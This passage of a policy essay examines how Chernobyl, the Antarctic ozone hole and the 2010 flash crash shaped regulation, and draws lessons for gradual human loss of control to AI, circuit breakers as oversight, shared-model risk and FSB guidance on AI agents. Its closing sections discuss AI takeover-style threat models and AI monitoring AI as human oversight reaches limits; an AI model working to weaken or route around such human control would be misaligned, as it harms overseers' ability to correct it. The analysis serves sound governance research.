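The last row shows the main change. When asked what difference the treaty would have made in April, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, said "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation," according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). Sweden's expert told the final drafting meeting that no earlier multilateral agreement had contained binding duties of this type.

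However, the drafts and the standing body had not been enough by themselves. In May 1985, less than a year before the accident, the State Department told GAO that governments were not ready to negotiate a global treaty on assistance. Many thought it would intrude on domestic matters such as nuclear safety regulation. The department saw "no prospect of an imminent change". A year later, governments had reversed their position, though the agency and the texts were the same.

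This is unusually good evidence that a focusing event can break a deadlock, though the letter concerned only the assistance treaty and gave an American view of other countries' motives. The Soviet Union had also become somewhat more open about nuclear safety before Chernobyl. In 1983 it told a meeting of the IAEA and its Western counterpart about a serious 1982 fire at a plant in Soviet Armenia, and it later agreed to join the IAEA's system for reporting incidents. But it is hard to believe that this slow improvement would have produced two treaties in 1986 without the accident.

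### Why Three Mile Island produced no treaty

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also drew worldwide attention to nuclear safety. It had substantial effects in the United States, where The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes more regulation and stricter enforcement. The accident showed how much help a damaged reactor might need. According to GAO, the technical staff on site grew from 10 to almost 2,000 within two weeks, and specialists from Italy, Japan, Spain, Switzerland and Taiwan took part in the recovery. In a 1982 IAEA survey, 44 of 56 countries said they might not be able to handle a major radiation accident alone.

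Governments therefore knew that they might need each other's help, and the United States proposed a treaty to settle practical questions such as who would pay and who would be liable if foreign advice made things worse. The State Department's list of unsettled legal questions even included whether a country had any duty to tell others about an accident. The proposal led to guidelines rather than a treaty.

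The most likely explanation is that Chernobyl contaminated other countries' territory, whereas after Three Mile Island foreign governments could only imagine having such a problem one day. The United States, the richest nuclear power, had dealt with the Three Mile Island accident within its borders, and other countries had suffered no harm to complain about. The Soviet Union also failed to warn other countries about Chernobyl, which made the lack of a rule requiring warnings obvious.

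Three Mile Island may still have contributed to the 1986 treaties. The American push began two years after the accident, and GAO used the accident to illustrate why assistance mattered. If the accident did prompt that push, it helped produce the drafts that governments used after Chernobyl, even though it had led to no international rule itself.

### Harm that neighbours could measure, from a known source

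Radioactivity is easy to detect far from its source, and it stands out enough from background levels that a plant's routine checks on its own staff can reveal an accident in another country. Sweden restricted grazing to keep contamination out of milk. West European governments estimated their economic losses at hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly from contaminated food.

With measurements, governments could agree that fallout had arrived, but they still disagreed about how much damage it had done and who should pay. The Soviet government refused to consider compensation, arguing that the food restrictions had been unnecessary and that no international legal mechanism existed for assigning liability. The 1986 conventions did not address this dispute.

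The cause was also not fully settled. After the evening of 28 April, nobody disputed which plant the fallout came from, but the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported in September that the IAEA's experts "cannot provide full confirmation" that Soviet changes to similar reactors would work as intended. This uncertainty did not delay the treaties because they apply to a release whatever went wrong inside the reactor, so it was enough to know the source. A treaty on reactor design would have needed a fuller explanation, and governments with many different reactors would have had to accept it.

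The treaties passed quickly partly because governments that used nuclear power saw them as a way to win public support for it. Italy's expert told the drafting meeting that it would be inadvisable to keep developing nuclear power without that support, and that a meaningful agreement would help to meet people's concerns. According to the IAEA's record, a delegate at the special session said that the future of the nuclear industry was at stake.

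### What the conventions left alone

The conventions govern warning and help after an accident. They set no requirements for reactor design or operation and no limit on the use of nuclear power. They do not even fit the definition of a narrow fix well, because better notification would not stop another reactor from exploding. Blix said in September 1986 that there was "no mood of dismantling nuclear power" among the agency's members.

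Even within this limited field, several governments wanted states to report more accidents than the final text required. Italy proposed a duty to report any significant release, whether or not it crossed a border. It objected that the final text let the country where the accident happened judge whether the release would spread abroad and whether it would matter there. The Netherlands asked states to report voluntarily any accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant. The conference referred such proposals to the Board for later discussion.

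A dispute over nuclear weapons almost prevented agreement on the convention's scope. Until the day before the drafting meeting ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons accidents, even an implicit one. Negotiators compromised by adding an article under which states "may" report accidents that the treaty does not cover. The five nuclear-weapon states separately promised to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour.

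The notification convention might not have produced an earlier warning in April 1986. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet investigation, blamed the delay on a failure to understand the scale of the accident or to realise that contamination would leave the country. If he was right, Soviet officials could have made the same mistake under the convention, because the duty to warn depends on a similar judgement. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* also lets a state that receives a request decide whether to help and on what terms.

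The IAEA did some work on prevention. It raised its annual safety budget from $6 million to $8 million and planned to increase its voluntary inspections of plant operations from three a year to about 20 by 1988. A treaty on the safety of the plants themselves took until 1994. Its preamble, reprinted in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), calls it an "incentive Convention" and reaffirms that responsibility for nuclear safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over a plant. The objection about domestic matters, which had blocked the American proposal before Chernobyl, still shaped this treaty.

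### Would the same approach work for a slow loss of control?

Much of the approach could work for a sudden AI failure that spreads across borders. Watanabe notes that by 1987 the UN Environment Programme had proposed similar conventions for chemical accidents, which are also sudden and can affect neighbouring countries. An AI agreement would need a body to receive warnings and a threshold for sending them. It would also need some protection against a government or company playing down its own accident, because the nuclear version relies heavily on the judgement of the state responsible.

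Gradual disempowerment is much harder to fit into this form. Under the notification convention, a government reports the accident's time and location, the facility involved and the characteristics of the release. A government whose officials had slowly come to rely on AI systems for most decisions could not provide any of these details. No foreign instrument would register the change either. A neighbouring government might notice its effects, such as a ministry employing fewer people, but could easily take them for ordinary modernisation.

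The lack of an outside source of harm may matter just as much. Sweden could object to Soviet fallout because Swedes had not chosen it. If every country hands over control to AI through its own companies and ministries, no government is clearly the injured party, and each may want to continue. Rules on how far a country can automate its economy or administration would also face the domestic-jurisdiction objection, which Chernobyl overcame only for effects that crossed a border.

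Preparing texts in advance is still worth copying, but what the texts cover matters. After Chernobyl, governments quickly adopted a stronger version of what experts had already written, and left broader duties for later. If the only draft AI agreements concern incident reporting, a crisis will probably produce a treaty on incident reporting. A prepared text on keeping people in charge of important decisions would give governments another option, but it might not be enough. Italy had also put its broader proposal in writing, and it failed because other governments opposed it.

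## The Antarctic ozone hole, 1985: a shock inside a slow harm

Chernobyl was a sudden accident, whereas damage to the ozone layer built up for years without anyone seeing or feeling it. In 1985, British scientists reported that the layer over their Antarctic station was thinning dramatically every spring. About two years later, governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals responsible, and they later agreed to stop using them altogether. Of the older precedents, this is the closest to what an optimist would hope for from a gradual loss of control, because a slow, invisible harm led to one striking discovery and a binding treaty then dealt with the cause. It is less clear how much the discovery contributed to the treaty.

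### From a hypothesis to a phase-out

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. Manufacturers once used synthetic chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and electronics because they don't burn, corrode or poison people. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Two other American scientists had already theorised that chlorine there would keep destroying ozone for decades. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator of the later treaty, recounted this history to the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005).

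| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis |
| March 1985 | Governments agree on the Vienna Convention, which covers research and cooperation but sets no limits |
| May 1985 | The British Antarctic Survey reports the ozone losses |
| December 1986 | Formal negotiations on limits begin |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | An international scientific panel blames CFCs for the hole |
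| January 1989 | The protocol enters into force |
| June 1990 | Governments agree in London to phase CFCs out completely |

The 1987 protocol called for a 50% reduction by 1999, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *Climate Change Negotiations* (2010). The policy lag was just over three and a half years measured from the Antarctic paper, but more than fourteen measured from the original hypothesis.

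British scientists had monitored Antarctic ozone since 1957–58 (Australian Antarctic Program, *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*). By 1984, the spring ozone layer over their Halley station was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades (UKRI, *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*). Yet recent models had predicted only small changes for at least the next decade (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*).

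The discovery could easily have come later. According to Benedick, the British team hesitated to publish because the results seemed too fantastic. American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the ozone losses because their computers automatically discarded readings so far below what the models predicted. UKRI records that Jonathan Shanklin, who co-wrote the paper, at first thought the losses might be peculiar to Antarctica and "only of scientific interest".

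A gradual buildup of chlorine caused an abrupt loss of ozone, so the slow process itself produced the shock. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about two without any visible effect on ozone, and then the springtime losses began. The ozone hole only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because specialists knew about it before the public did and hardly anyone lived under it.

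### Did the hole produce the treaty?

Many accounts say or imply that it did. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says the discovery "spurred on" governments, and Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* says international efforts to regulate CFCs "gained little traction" before it. Robert Reinstein, the alternate chief US negotiator in Montreal, called the hole "one of the big events affecting the negotiations" in an oral history for ADST, which collects American diplomats' recollections.

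Benedick, by contrast, says most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the negotiations, because it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause. Measurements showed no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. In his view, the treaty was a preventive step against a theoretical danger, not a response to a harmful event.

The timing partly supports him. When governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, two months before the Antarctic paper, they also asked the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to reopen talks on limits and aim to finish within two years. Negotiations would have taken place without the hole, though they might well have failed. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union all opposed controls.

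Negotiators also had a good reason to leave the hole out of their official case. If they had relied on it and scientists had then found a natural cause, opponents could have used the mistake against the whole treaty. But delegates knew about the hole. The *New York Times* printed a satellite map of it in November 1985, and television programmes later showed animated versions. Bob Watson, the NASA scientist who chaired the international ozone assessment, showed pictures of it at the start of the Montreal talks. One delegate compared the hole to testimony that a judge strikes from the record after the jury has heard it.

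The hole therefore probably made delegates more willing to agree, even though it was not part of the formal argument. Both American accounts could be broadly right, but they are recollections from years later, and Benedick was using the story to argue that governments should act before they have proof.

The evidence that the hole mattered is stronger for the period after 1987. An international expedition was measuring the chemistry over Antarctica during the final talks, but its first results came out about two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible for the hole. The panel also found small but significant ozone losses over the populated northern hemisphere. Further studies indicated that holding chlorine at its existing level would make the Antarctic losses permanent, so the halving agreed in Montreal no longer looked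 like enough.

*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) gives science a smaller part in what followed. It argues that the March 1988 report was not conclusive and did not call for any particular policy, and that the key event came later that month, when DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, decided to endorse a complete phase-out. However, DuPont managers attributed that decision to the growing scientific evidence, so the findings seem to have affected policy partly by changing what the company was willing to support.

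Scientists took almost three years to establish publicly what had caused the hole. By then a treaty already existed, and its provisions for regular expert review gave governments a way to tighten it. Scientists who explain a shock after the opportunity to make policy has passed may not have a treaty like this to build on.

### Substitutes, industry and American support

Many conditions unrelated to Antarctica also favoured the treaty. American companies had already given up CFCs in most spray cans. Consumers had begun to avoid CFC sprays in the mid-1970s, and in 1977 Congress authorised regulators to act against substances that might "reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer. European producers faced no comparable law, so American producers had a reason to want rules that applied to everyone.

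DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. In 1986 it revived this research and endorsed an international cap on the growth of emissions. That September, an American coalition of about 500 CFC producers and users also accepted international controls. Many observers thought that DuPont hoped to sell the replacements before its rivals could. Britain's ICI did not yet have substitutes, and European companies had close ties to their governments. Benedick recalls coming across an official European negotiating instruction drafted on a French CFC producer's letterhead.

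In 1987, many uses of CFCs had no good substitute. Falkner reports that in 1988 the industry did not expect to make a leading replacement for CFC refrigerants on a commercial scale before 1993. A year later, DuPont said it would start production by the end of 1990. Electronics companies had insisted that they could not do without CFC-113, which they used to clean circuit boards, but worldwide consumption fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. The treaty helped to create a market for substitutes by assuring companies that demand for CFCs would fall. It worked because substitutes were feasible and a modest first target gave companies time to develop them.

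American support was also crucial, but scholars disagree about the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States would have gained from making the required cuts even if it had acted alone, because they would prevent so much harm to its own people. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, disputes a later newspaper article in which Sunstein credited Ronald Reagan's use of cost-benefit analysis. In Grundmann's account, a coalition of scientists, officials and diplomats pushed the treaty through despite long resistance from the White House.

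Grundmann's account fits the late struggle inside the administration better. Opponents of the treaty tried to reverse the American position and claimed that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. The ridicule that followed helped persuade Reagan to back strong controls. Even so, Sunstein's point about costs may explain why the coalition could win, since it was asking the country to do something that would probably pay for itself.

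The hole therefore looks like one of several causes of the treaty. Without the hole, the change in American industry might still have led to a treaty, but probably a later or weaker one.

### Climate change has had many shocks

Climate change is also a slow, global harm from long-lasting gases, but it has been much harder to control. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol did not enter into force until 2005. According to Sunstein, the United States rejected it, many countries that had ratified it were not meeting their obligations, and China had no obligations to meet. Striking events such as heatwaves, floods and storms kept occurring during this period.

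In a 2001 address, Benedick recalled that the hot summer of 1988 led to magazine covers showing the Empire State Building or the Eiffel Tower partly under water. The next few summers were more normal, and public interest faded. He thought the exaggeration had also hardened industry opposition. This is one negotiator's impression, but quantitative research also finds that extreme weather has limited effects.

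Konisky, Hughes and Kaylor (2016), in *Extreme weather events and climate change concern*, matched answers from a large American survey to official records of extreme weather near the respondents. People who had recently experienced more extreme weather were modestly more concerned about climate change. Extreme weather over longer periods had no such effect, so the added concern seems to fade unless new events renew it.

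Votes on costly measures are a harder test of public support than survey answers. *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Hazlett and Mildenberger, 2020) compared votes on climate-related ballot measures across small census areas in California. Support was 5 to 6 percentage points higher within 5 kilometres of a recent wildfire, but the effect was close to zero beyond 15 kilometres and in mainly Republican areas. The fires seem to have persuaded people who already accepted the underlying problem to do more about it.

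*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) followed 85 countries over eight years and found that those with more frequent or more severe disasters generally did not improve their disaster policies more than others. These policies cover preparation for disasters, which is much easier for governments than cutting emissions. If disasters don't reliably lead even to narrow fixes, they seem unlikely to produce rules that address a deeper cause.

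None of these studies tests whether a disaster can lead to an international treaty, and a rare disaster that does might not show up in an average. But they make it unlikely that climate policy has been slow because there were too few shocks. Costs are a more likely explanation. Sunstein notes that prominent American analyses projected that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States far more than the country would gain from it. With ozone, rich countries could also afford to help poorer ones avoid building CFC industries. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that the likely victims of climate change are relatively poor and cannot pay wealthy emitters to stop.

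### Which of these advantages would apply to AI?

Scientists could measure ozone as a single quantity and compare it with readings from before the damage. Greenhouse gases are also easy to measure, but they harm people through weather, which also varies naturally, so a single hot summer proves little. Human influence over the economy, culture and the state is harder to measure than either. Researchers could begin tracking partial indicators, such as how often officials overrule the AI systems that advise them. Finding that a government had not overruled its systems once in a year might be as startling as the Antarctic readings. But researchers would need records from earlier years for comparison, and somebody would have to keep funding measurements that looked dull for decades. The British government stopped funding the Antarctic research in 1985, and American chemical manufacturers paid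 for it instead because they wanted the uncertainty resolved.

It also helped that few companies produced CFCs. The joint programmes they set up to test substitutes began with thirteen companies and grew to only seventeen. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, too. But while limiting CFC production automatically limited CFC use, limits on AI developers would not determine how much a hospital, bank or ministry delegates to the systems it already has. People can also copy software far more easily than a chemical plant.

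The biggest difference may be that delegating work to AI lacks an affordable alternative. A refrigerator without CFCs still keeps food cold, so people could give up the chemicals without losing the benefit. The obvious alternative to delegation is to keep people doing the work, which is often slower and more expensive. A closer equivalent to a CFC substitute would be an AI system that did the work well while leaving people able to understand and overrule it. If a large developer could sell such systems, it might favour rules that required them, much as DuPont came to favour limits on CFCs. But these systems would protect human control only if people kept the skill and authority to exercise it.

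Countries would also have to deal with rivals that refused to join. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty and allowed restrictions on products that contained them. Reinstein told ADST that the aim was to stop a country such as South Korea from gaining a commercial advantage by staying out. The protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. An AI agreement could use similar measures, but while inspectors can test a refrigerator for CFCs, they can't tell from a product whether a person or a machine made the decisions behind it.

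Finally, the damage was still reversible when scientists discovered it. Natural processes continually create ozone, so the layer can recover once chlorine levels fall, though ADST puts its return to 1980 levels as late as 2050 to 2070. Ozone loss also did not weaken the governments that had to respond to it. A gradual loss of control would probably be reversible only in its early years, because the skills people lose by delegating, unlike ozone, would not come back on their own.

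## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and automated trading

The "flash crash" of 2010 came from people handing decisions to machines, unlike the shocks that led to the Chernobyl and ozone treaties, which are precedents for international action. Over the preceding years, computer programs had taken over most of the buying and selling of American shares. On the afternoon of 6 May, prices plunged and recovered within about 20 minutes. American regulators had a first rule in force five weeks later, but it did not reduce the role of computers in trading.

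### From the trading floor to algorithms

Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) made up nearly 80% of the value of the US stock market. Until October 2006, people traded these shares mainly by hand on the exchange's floor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), published less than four months before the crash, describes how quickly this changed. The average time the NYSE took to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over roughly the same period, daily trades in NYSE-listed shares rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million, while the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268.

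Much of this activity was high-frequency trading, in which firms use very fast programs to buy and sell on their own account, often holding a position only briefly. The SEC noted that estimates of high-frequency trading's share of US equity volume varied widely but were typically 50% or higher. The fully automated share of volume was higher, because ordinary fund managers also used algorithms to split up and place their orders.

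The SEC had encouraged the move to automated trading. Under the old rules, other markets had to respect the best price on the NYSE's floor, even though a person there needed several seconds to honour it. In 2005 the SEC limited this protection to automated quotations. Nearly everyone who commented on the proposal considered protecting manual quotations seriously outdated. The NYSE automated soon afterwards.

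Automation also removed some obligations. On the old trading floor, dealers called specialists had a duty to help keep the market orderly in return for certain trading privileges. High-frequency firms did much of the same work without the duty or the privileges. In January 2010, the SEC asked whether their orders were "phantom liquidity that disappears when most needed". Liquidity is the ability to trade promptly without moving the price much, and it disappeared during the crash that May.

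### What happened on 6 May

The main official account is a report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. It describes two connected failures, first in futures on the S&P 500 share index and then in individual shares.

1. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.
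2. At 2:32 pm, a large investor began to sell 75,000 "E-Mini" futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares. Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash* names the seller as Waddell & Reed, an American fund manager. Its algorithm aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and soon began to sell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This passing back and forth raised the volume, so the seller's algorithm sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.
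4. The index fell about 3% in four minutes. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets sold shares as well, which carried the fall into the stock market.
5. At 2:45:28 pm, the futures exchange's computers stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price began to recover.
6. Individual shares kept falling. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause after extreme price moves so that staff could assess the situation. So many paused at about the same time that some shares had almost no buyers left.
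7. As firms returned, most prices recovered by about 3 pm.

More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny or less, others for as much as $100,000. Procter & Gamble, one of America's largest companies, fell by about 36%, according to SEC testimony from 20 May. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points before closing down 3.2%. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades they judged erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

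The crash meets Birkland's criteria for a focusing event about as well as Chernobyl does. It was sudden and rare, it hurt a definable group, and officials saw it at the same time as everyone else. It also resulted directly from the gradual automation of trading, and happened less than four years after the NYSE automated.

The cause of the crash remained in dispute after the joint report appeared. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* expressed disappointment that regulators had traced such a large event to a single trade. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he issued as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) read the same report as showing that there was "no one culprit". The futures exchange objected that the big order had made up less than 9% of the volume while it was being filled. The algorithm had also sold fewer than half of its contracts when the price bottomed out, and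 it kept selling as the market rose.

In April 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the E-Mini market on 6 May 2010 and many other days. The joint report had not mentioned him. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to push the price down. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains in dispute.

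Everyone in this dispute accepted that fast automated trading had spread the fall, but they disagreed about what started it. The cause matters for policy. A badly designed order or a dishonest trader calls for better order handling or policing, but if any large order might set off a similar fall, a broader remedy is needed. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*, written for Congress in 2014, summarises the official finding as a middle position, in which high-frequency trading did not cause the crash but may have made it worse.

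### How long each response took

Regulators acted before they had established the cause of the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final findings to 30 September 2010, more than three months after the first new rule took effect. The rule was a circuit breaker, which automatically stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price rose or fell by 10% within five minutes.

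| Response | In force | Lag from the crash | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock circuit breakers (US) | June 2010 | 5 weeks | Halts a share after a 10% move |
| Market access rule (US) | July 2011 | 14 months | Makes brokers screen orders automatically before they reach an exchange |
| IOSCO recommendations | October 2011 | 17 months | Advises regulators on automated trading, without binding them |
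| Limit up-limit down (US) | From April 2013 | 35 months | Blocks trades outside a moving price band, and pauses a share that stays at its edge |
| Regulation SCI (US) | November 2015 | 5½ years | Makes exchanges and similar institutions test their systems and plan for failures |
| MiFID II (EU) | January 2018 | 7 years 8 months | Requires testing, circuit breakers and the means to cancel all of an algorithm's orders |
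| Consolidated audit trail (US) | Broker reporting from June 2020 | 10 years | Lets regulators trace orders across markets |

The quickest measures needed little new agreement. Exchanges already used market-wide circuit breakers, and the futures exchange's five-second pause had just appeared to work. The SEC had already proposed the market access rule in January 2010. The audit trail, however, required exchanges and brokers to build and pay for a vast shared database. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told the Senate in December that the audit trail was still at the proposal stage.

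A software failure at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, severely tested the market access rule about a year after it took effect. In late July 2012, Knight began installing new software on the eight servers that handled certain orders, but missed one. When the software went into use on 1 August, obsolete code on that server began sending orders without recognising when they had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million unintended trades and lost over $460 million. While looking for the fault, staff made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. The firm needed an emergency rescue and merged with a competitor the next year.

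After Knight's failure, the SEC fined the company $12 million in 2013 for inadequate safeguards, in its first case under the market access rule. In 2014 the SEC also adopted Regulation SCI, partly in response to Knight and other technical failures. The regulation took effect 39 months after the Knight incident. It covered exchanges, clearing houses and large trading venues but left out most brokers, including firms like Knight.

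The international response was slower and weaker. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together national market regulators, had a relevant mandate. In late 2010 the G20 asked it for recommendations on the risks of new trading technology, but it could only advise. The first binding rules covering several countries were in MiFID II, a broad EU law on financial markets that governments also had other reasons to pass. By contrast, a treaty entered into force within six months of the Chernobyl accident. The difference is probably partly because the flash crash occurred mainly in American markets, where two national agencies could repair the damage themselves, and other countries had no harm to complain about.

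### Safer delegation, not less of it

None of these measures gave trading decisions back to people. The circuit breakers paused the machines for a few minutes. The market access rule required brokers to check orders with other software, since no person could check thousands of orders a second. Regulation SCI made the machines more reliable. These measures were all useful, and most fit the definition of a narrow fix.

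MiFID II came closest to regulating the delegation of trading to algorithms. Under its detailed rules, a designated person must authorise an algorithm before a firm deploys it, and staff must monitor trading as it happens. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. These requirements keep somebody responsible for the system but do not limit how much trading a firm can automate.

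Regulators and legislators also considered more restrictive measures, but none became law. In its January 2010 review, the SEC asked whether orders should have to stay in the market for a minimum time, such as one second, before a trader could cancel them. The European Parliament backed a minimum of half a second in 2012, but the final version of MiFID II left it out. Members of Congress proposed taxes on financial trades, which would have made high-frequency strategies less profitable, and the SEC's chair announced plans in 2014 for a rule against aggressive short-term trading in fragile markets. These measures would mostly have made automated trading slower or less frequent, and an extra half-second would have given a person too little time to do much.

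The broader review also slowed. Flanagan (2014), in *Equity Market Structure Review Takes Shape*, quotes Michael Piwowar, an SEC commissioner, as saying that the agency had "effectively abandoned" it. His criticism may be too strong. Luparello (2016), an SEC official, told the Senate that market structure remained a primary focus and listed several new proposals. But those proposals concerned the transparency of private trading venues, the oversight of certain brokers, and the size of price steps, not the amount of automation.

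The SEC's mandate helps to explain this. In 1975, Congress told it to promote efficient execution, competition and transparent prices, and said that new data-processing techniques created an opportunity for better markets. Automation served those aims fairly well. Its supporters could point to narrower gaps between buying and selling prices, which make trading cheaper. The SEC therefore had good reason to make automated trading safer, but little reason to ask whether people should do more of the trading.

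The share of trading by high-frequency firms fell somewhat after the crash, but apparently not because of the new rules. Estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service put this share as high as two-thirds of US stock trades between 2008 and 2011 and at about half by 2014. Its *High Frequency Trading* (2016) gives roughly 55% for the United States and about 40% for Europe. Profits fell more steeply. One research firm estimated that US revenues from high-frequency trading dropped from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.3 billion in 2014. The explanations in the 2014 report are lower trading volumes, higher exchange fees and tougher competition, partly because other investors had bought similar technology.

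Trading therefore remained largely automated even though high-frequency firms had a smaller share of it. In 2016 Luparello described US equity markets as "dominated by computer algorithms". In 2020 SEC staff called the use of algorithms in trading "pervasive in today's markets", in a passage reprinted in Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Report on Algorithmic Trading*.

It is harder to show that the fixes helped automation spread. They removed one argument against it, and investors might have trusted automated markets less if shares had kept selling for a penny. But most of the shift to automation happened before the crash, and competition gave firms a strong reason to keep automating. The Congressional Research Service (2016) lists later shocks, such as violent price swings in US government bonds on 15 October 2014 and a fall of more than 1,000 points in the Dow early on 24 August 2015.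 Regulators studied both and adjusted their safeguards, again without trying to reduce automation.

The flash crash is discouraging for anyone who hopes that an early shock would be enough to restore human control. In 2010, manual trading was a recent memory, and many people who had done it were still working. It was still feasible, though expensive, to return some decisions to them, but hardly anyone with the power to do so wanted to.

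### Do circuit breakers keep people in control?

A good reply to this criticism is that people can remain in control of a market without making every trade. Most trades are minor decisions that a machine can make more cheaply, and people need only be able to intervene when prices stop making sense. Circuit breakers give them that chance. Shortly after the crash, Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would give markets time to restore order. The cancelled trades also support this view, since people examined what the machines had done and reversed some of it.

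If the reply is right, the regulators may have protected the only part of human control whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A similar approach could suit other uses of AI, with machines making routine decisions and stopping when something unusual happens.

However, the events of 2010 show how much this depends on what people can do during the pause. Computers triggered and ended the five-second halt in futures trading, too quickly for anyone to investigate. Deeth Williams Wall's *SEC Issues Flash Crash Report* describes a five-minute pause as more promising, but reports doubts about whether even that would be enough, given the sophistication of trading algorithms and the close links between markets worldwide. According to the joint report, some firms switched to manual trading on 6 May but had to concentrate on a limited number of shares because their staff could not keep up with the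 volume. Knight's employees had 45 minutes to intervene, and their intervention increased the losses.

Stopping one part of a connected market can also disturb the rest. On 6 May, the pauses built into individual firms' trading systems made sense for each firm, but together they removed the buyers. The Bank of England later said that pauses in futures trading may have amplified the pound's abrupt fall in October 2016, according to The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*. On 24 August 2015, the limit up-limit down system halted trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder for traders to value some funds.

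Circuit breakers therefore preserve human control in a sudden emergency, as long as skilled people are available and have enough time to act. They do not help against a gradual loss of control, because they respond only to abrupt price changes. A market could shift from mostly human decisions to entirely automated ones without triggering a circuit breaker.

### AI agents and shared models

The trading programs of 2010 followed fairly narrow instructions, but financial firms are now introducing AI agents that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The main international body examining this is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The G20 set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis.

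In June 2026, the FSB opened a consultation on how firms should adopt AI. Its draft guidance "strongly" encouraged company boards to consider safeguards, including for agents, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). It lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work as uses already under way, but does not list independent trading. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents that could work alone for hours during 2026, but did not consider longer-running agents ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

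The FSB's warning about shared models describes the risk most similar to the flash crash. If ten funds rely on the same model and it misinterprets the news, they may all sell at once, whereas if only one fund uses that model, the other nine can buy what it sells. The FSB is also concerned about firms relying on the same data and on a few suppliers of computing and models. In 2010, different firms' algorithms reacted in similar ways to the same falling prices. Shared models could make firms react alike to almost anything, even before prices have moved.

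A circuit breaker would still stop such a fall, but many firms using the same model might reach the same conclusion during the pause and resume selling afterwards. Using more varied models would address the problem better, but as in the hypothetical food supply, firms would still leave just as many decisions to AI.

Supervisors don't yet know how common the problem is. An FSB report on monitoring AI adoption, summarised by A-Team Insight, recommends regularly collecting small, comparable sets of data and lists algorithmic trading among the subjects that need closer study. Officials could eventually use such data as an indicator to act on before a crash. The data would be more useful if it covered which trading decisions people still make, as well as which models firms use.

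The FSB has since finalised 12 sound practices for adopting AI, but they are a weak prepared text. The consultation version, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), states that the board's decisions create no legal obligations. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* notes that the FSB does not intend the practices as an international standard, though the law firm expects that supervisors may still come to use them as a yardstick. According to The Asian Banker, the guidance also points banks towards using AI to monitor AI as human oversight reaches its limits. That may be the only practical way to supervise very fast systems, but it also delegates part of the oversight to AI, much like the repairs in Christiano's 2021 story.

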